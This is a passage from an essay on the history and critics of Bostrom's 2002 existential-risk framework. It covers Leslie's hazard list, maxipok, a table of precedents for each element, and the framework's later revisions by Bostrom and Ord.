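- He leaves out chemical warfare, an ice age caused by an interstellar cloud, the breakdown of a complex system, the failure of some other vital technology, and negative utilitarianism.

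The ozone layer shows how much classifying these hazards depends on judgement. Leslie feared that losing it might kill the ocean's phytoplankton and much else. Bostrom writes only of "thinning", which is milder, so the two may not disagree about the facts. But a reader who saw only Bostrom's grid would not know that ozone loss had been listed as a threat to human survival.

Some of this overlap would exist even if Bostrom had never read Leslie's book. Anyone listing global dangers in 2002 would have thought of nuclear war and asteroids. Vacuum decay and gray goo are better evidence of influence, because far fewer people worried about them. Bostrom also refers readers to Leslie's first two chapters for several of the hazards, and in 1998, while discussing Leslie's doomsday argument, he had named gray goo and high-energy physics among the threats to humanity. He had probably learned about gray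 goo from the nanotechnologists, though, so Leslie may not have been his only source.

Apart from the aliens, almost nothing in the other three classes has a clear counterpart in Leslie's list. Leslie was looking for ways humans might die out, so he had no reason to include a world government that kept everybody alive but stopped progress for ever.

### Why ordinary precautions fail

The earlier lists also contain no explanation of why the dangers need special treatment as a group. Bostrom argued in 2001 that existential risks have a "cluster of features" that make ordinary risk management ineffective, a point he mentions in both the Foresight notice and the May abstract.

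One feature of these hazards is that we can't learn to manage them by trial and error. People made cars and aeroplanes safer by studying crashes, but nobody would be left to study human extinction. We have to anticipate such a disaster and pay for precautions before one has ever happened. Schell had made a similar point about nuclear war in 1982, writing that we have no spare Earths to experiment on.

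Our instincts and institutions are also poorly prepared for these hazards, because they developed in response to disasters that happened many times, such as epidemics, earthquakes and wars. Bostrom thinks we may not be frightened enough of something that has never happened.

Safety from extinction is also what economists call a global public good, because nobody can keep the benefit to themselves. Suppose a country could spend $10 billion on a programme worth $100 billion to the world, but would receive only 5 per cent of the benefit. It would lose $5 billion by paying for the programme alone, so it has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay, as does every other country. Bostrom took the concept from economics and cites *Global Public Goods* (1999), a collection edited by Inge Kaul and others.

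The harm from an existential catastrophe falls on all later generations, who can't vote or pay for protection. Bostrom cites economists on how much to discount benefits to those generations.

These features don't apply equally to every hazard. In a note, Bostrom admits that small meteor strikes help us estimate how often large ones happen. People can also learn from limited epidemics, and he says the measures used against them would reduce the danger from worse ones. The argument against trial and error is strongest for self-copying machines and superintelligence, where the first serious accident might leave no chance to learn from it. Most of the features are familiar from economics or the debate about nuclear weapons, but they give governments a practical reason to treat the hazards together, and a magazine list doesn't provide one.

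### Maxipok

Bostrom makes this category of risk a priority through Maxipok, his rule of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential disaster. He contrasts it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Maximin is useless here because a bubble of vacuum decay from a distant galaxy might destroy us whatever we do, so every action has extinction as its worst result. Bostrom concludes that maximin would have us choose whatever makes our last days most pleasant, and so all start partying.

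Maxipok has the same form as a rule for investors that the economist A. D. Roy proposed in 1952. Roy thought an investor should first decide what level of loss would be disastrous, then minimize the chance of losing that much. In maxipok, humanity takes the place of the investor, and existential disaster takes the place of the loss. Bostrom doesn't cite Roy, and putting safety first is a simple enough idea that people could think of it independently.

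Rules of this kind ignore differences between outcomes on the same side of the line. Suppose one plan has a 90 per cent chance of a good future worth 1, another has an 89 per cent chance of a future worth 2, and disaster is worth nothing. The second plan has the higher expected value, 1.78 against 0.90, but under maxipok the first plan is better. Bostrom can partly answer this, because he also counts a future that falls drastically short of what was possible as a disaster. But he doesn't say how far short is drastic, and a future half as good as it might have been presumably doesn't qualify.

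William MacAskill raises a related problem in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from 2025. He supposes that we have an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and that if we do, we can expect a future only 10 per cent as good as it could be. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Making survival certain would add 0.02, while making the future as good as possible would add 0.72, or 36 times as much. A future with only a tenth of its possible value might already count as a shriek, in which case following maxipok would mean trying to avoid it. Futures that are quite good but could be much better are harder cases for Bostrom.

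### Dating the parts

Each part of Bostrom's framework has its own history. The idea that humans could die out by natural means is nearly two centuries older than his paper. Beard and Torres trace it to Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville's *The Last Man* (1805), a novel in which infertility shrinks the population. H. G. Wells considered several possible causes of extinction in "The Extinction of Man", a short essay published in a collection in 1897, which Beard and Bronson describe as not entirely serious.

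| Element | Earliest precedent found | Evidence of a link to Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| The name | None before spring 2001 | He writes "what I call 'existential risks'" |
| The grid | Asimov (1979), for ranking by scale | Weak: resemblance only |
| Extinction clause | De Grainville (1805), for the idea; the *Transhumanist Declaration* (1998), for "intelligent life" | None for the novel; good for the Declaration, which he signed |
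| Potential clause | Huxley (1932), for permanent stagnation; Hanson (1998), for pairing a permanent limit with extinction | Moderate: he cites both, but not for the definition |
| Names of the classes | Eliot (1925) and Earman (1995) | Conclusive: he credits them |
| Classes based on outcome | Asimov (1979) | Weak: resemblance only |
| List of hazards | Wells (1897), in brief; Asimov (1979), at book length | None for either; strong for Leslie's list of 1996 |
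| No trial and error | Schell (1982) | Weak: resemblance only |
| Global public good | Kaul and others (1999), for the general concept | Strong: he cites the book |
| Stakes for later generations | Sidgwick (1874) | Weak: no citation |
| Maxipok | Roy (1952), for the form of the rule | Weak: resemblance only |

Any of these contributions may have an earlier precedent. The name is the one most safely credited to Bostrom, because he claimed it at the time. The clause about potential is harder to attribute. The Declaration and Hanson had both mentioned a loss of progress alongside extinction, but neither had turned these outcomes into a definition that could cover other hazards.

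Asimov's classes are also only a partial precedent for Bostrom's grid, because they measure how much a disaster destroys but have no separate scale for what happens to the people affected. Bostrom's grid has such a scale, which is why he can put death and permanent enslavement in the same column.

### When the subject began

Beard and Torres date existential risk studies, as a unified field, to Bostrom's paper. They say he treated existential risk as a whole, while earlier work tended to focus on specific threats. They also say that earlier writers worried about extinction and the collapse of civilization, but his concern was lost potential.

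The claim about specific threats is too strong, even with the words "tended to". Beard and Torres themselves credit Asimov with a book on the full range of catastrophes, and they describe *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which used a computer model to study population, pollution and resource depletion together. Leslie is an even clearer exception, because his doomsday argument concerns extinction from any cause and so he had to treat extinction as a single subject. He also gave one estimate for the total risk.

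Their claim about potential holds up better. Leslie thought extinction was terrible because of the lives that would never happen, but he didn't list other ways to lose them. Bostrom made permanent loss the test for inclusion, so he could leave out disasters that Asimov and *Discover* had included and add some in which nobody dies.

Whether this makes 2002 the beginning of a field depends partly on later events. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, and other researchers adopted his term. If they hadn't, his paper might now look like one more survey. The British astronomer Martin Rees discussed many of the same dangers in *Our Final Century* (2003), so the subject was already attracting attention outside Bostrom's circle.

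Thomas Moynihan traces a much longer history in *X-Risk* (2020). He thinks people began to realize that humanity could go extinct during the Enlightenment, when they stopped assuming that the universe would always contain minds and values. Religious prophecies of the apocalypse gave the end of the world a purpose, whereas extinction would end all purposes. His account fits the older entries in the table, especially the extinction clause and the stakes for later generations. It explains less about why someone would put a stagnant but happy society in the same category in 2002, which has more to do with the transhumanists.

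Beard and Torres agree that the idea of extinction took a long time to develop. Most scientists doubted that any species could die out until Georges Cuvier showed, around 1800, that mammoths had. Many people thought humans stood apart from nature until Darwin persuaded them otherwise, and religion encouraged them to expect some kind of survival. Until the second half of the twentieth century, scientists also didn't agree on anything that could kill everyone, apart from the universe eventually running down. This helps to explain why a list like Bostrom's couldn't have appeared much earlier. An author in 1900 could imagine human extinction, but wouldn't have known about nuclear weapons, nanotechnology or vacuum decay.

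### The techno-utopian charge

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who had both worked on existential risk, criticized the field's dominant approach, which they called "techno-utopian". They said it rested on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism, the view that our effects on the distant future matter most. Few people hold this combination of views, so they thought it a poor basis for decisions that affect everyone. They wanted researchers to separate the study of how humanity might die out from the question of which futures are desirable.

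Their charge is partly right, because nobody can identify a crunch or a shriek without a view of posthumanity. But one can list ways humanity could go extinct, and argue that countries will spend too little on preventing extinction, without any such view.

Separating the two questions would make the study of extinction less controversial. But a permanent worldwide tyranny might be nearly as bad as extinction, and researchers who set aside all judgements about desirable futures couldn't say so. Defenders of Bostrom's broad category can argue that almost everyone would want to avoid such a tyranny, whatever they think of becoming posthuman. That is a good reason to keep a broad category, but not to make posthumanity the standard.

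### Atrocities that humanity survives

In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory* (2021), Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods say Bostrom sets the bar for an existential risk "incredibly and unnecessarily high". They argue that this puts violence on a planetary scale in a less important category if humanity survives it.

The text gives them some support. Bostrom writes that, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, the worst wars and plagues so far are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He classes genocide as local and adds in brackets that it happened to several Indian nations, though it was not local for the people who lost their nation.

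But Schuster and Woods go too far when they describe the excluded disasters as those causing mass suffering without extinction. The permanent enslavement of all humanity would be an existential disaster in Bostrom's scheme. He also says that calling a risk endurable doesn't mean it is acceptable or "not very serious".

Survivable atrocities get low priority when someone combines the grid with maxipok and a very large estimate of the future population. The grid alone doesn't imply that anyone should neglect them. With Sagan's figure of 500 trillion future people, reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 500,000 would save as many lives, on average, as preventing the certain deaths of a billion people. Someone who accepted that calculation might spend nothing to save the billion.

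Bostrom could resist this conclusion in two ways. Maxipok is only a rule of thumb, so a government needn't spend everything on existential risk. Many precautions also help against both existential and smaller disasters, since preventing a nuclear war or containing an epidemic saves lives whether or not it would have killed everyone. Even so, he contrasts work on existential risk with "feel-good projects" and wants the public to give it more credit than other philanthropy. The people who lose out from that change in priorities could reasonably call it a demotion.

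### What lasted

Bostrom had revised the framework by 2011, when he promised "an improved classification scheme" in the abstract of *The concept of existential risk*. The version he published in *Global Policy* in 2013 has four plainly named classes instead of the bangs and whimpers borrowed from Eliot. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) reduces the classes to three.

| Bostrom, 2002 | Bostrom, 2013 | Ord, 2020 |
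|---|---|---|
| Bang | Human extinction | Extinction |
| Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Unrecoverable collapse or unrecoverable dystopia |
| Shriek | Flawed realization | Unrecoverable dystopia |
| Whimper | Subsequent ruination | No separate class |

The revised definition covers only "premature" extinction, which makes clear why extinction when the last stars die wouldn't count. It also refers to the potential for "desirable" development, so the definition itself now contains the value judgement. The grid adds levels for harms that affect later generations, which the 2002 version had put under "global", and Maxipok is almost unchanged.

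In 2013 Bostrom defines stagnation as a failure to reach "technological maturity" rather than a failure to become posthuman. A technologically mature civilization has come close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that it could achieve. The new definition sounds more neutral, but a contented society that permanently gave up advanced technology would still count as a disaster. Joy would have had much the same objection to both definitions.

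Ord moves further from the original by treating humanity's potential as the whole range of futures still open to us. He recommends making humanity safe first, then taking a long time to decide what to do with the future. A society that chose to stay human after this "long reflection" would not necessarily have suffered a catastrophe. This partly answers Cremer and Kemp's objection, although someone would still have to decide who took part in the reflection and when it ended.
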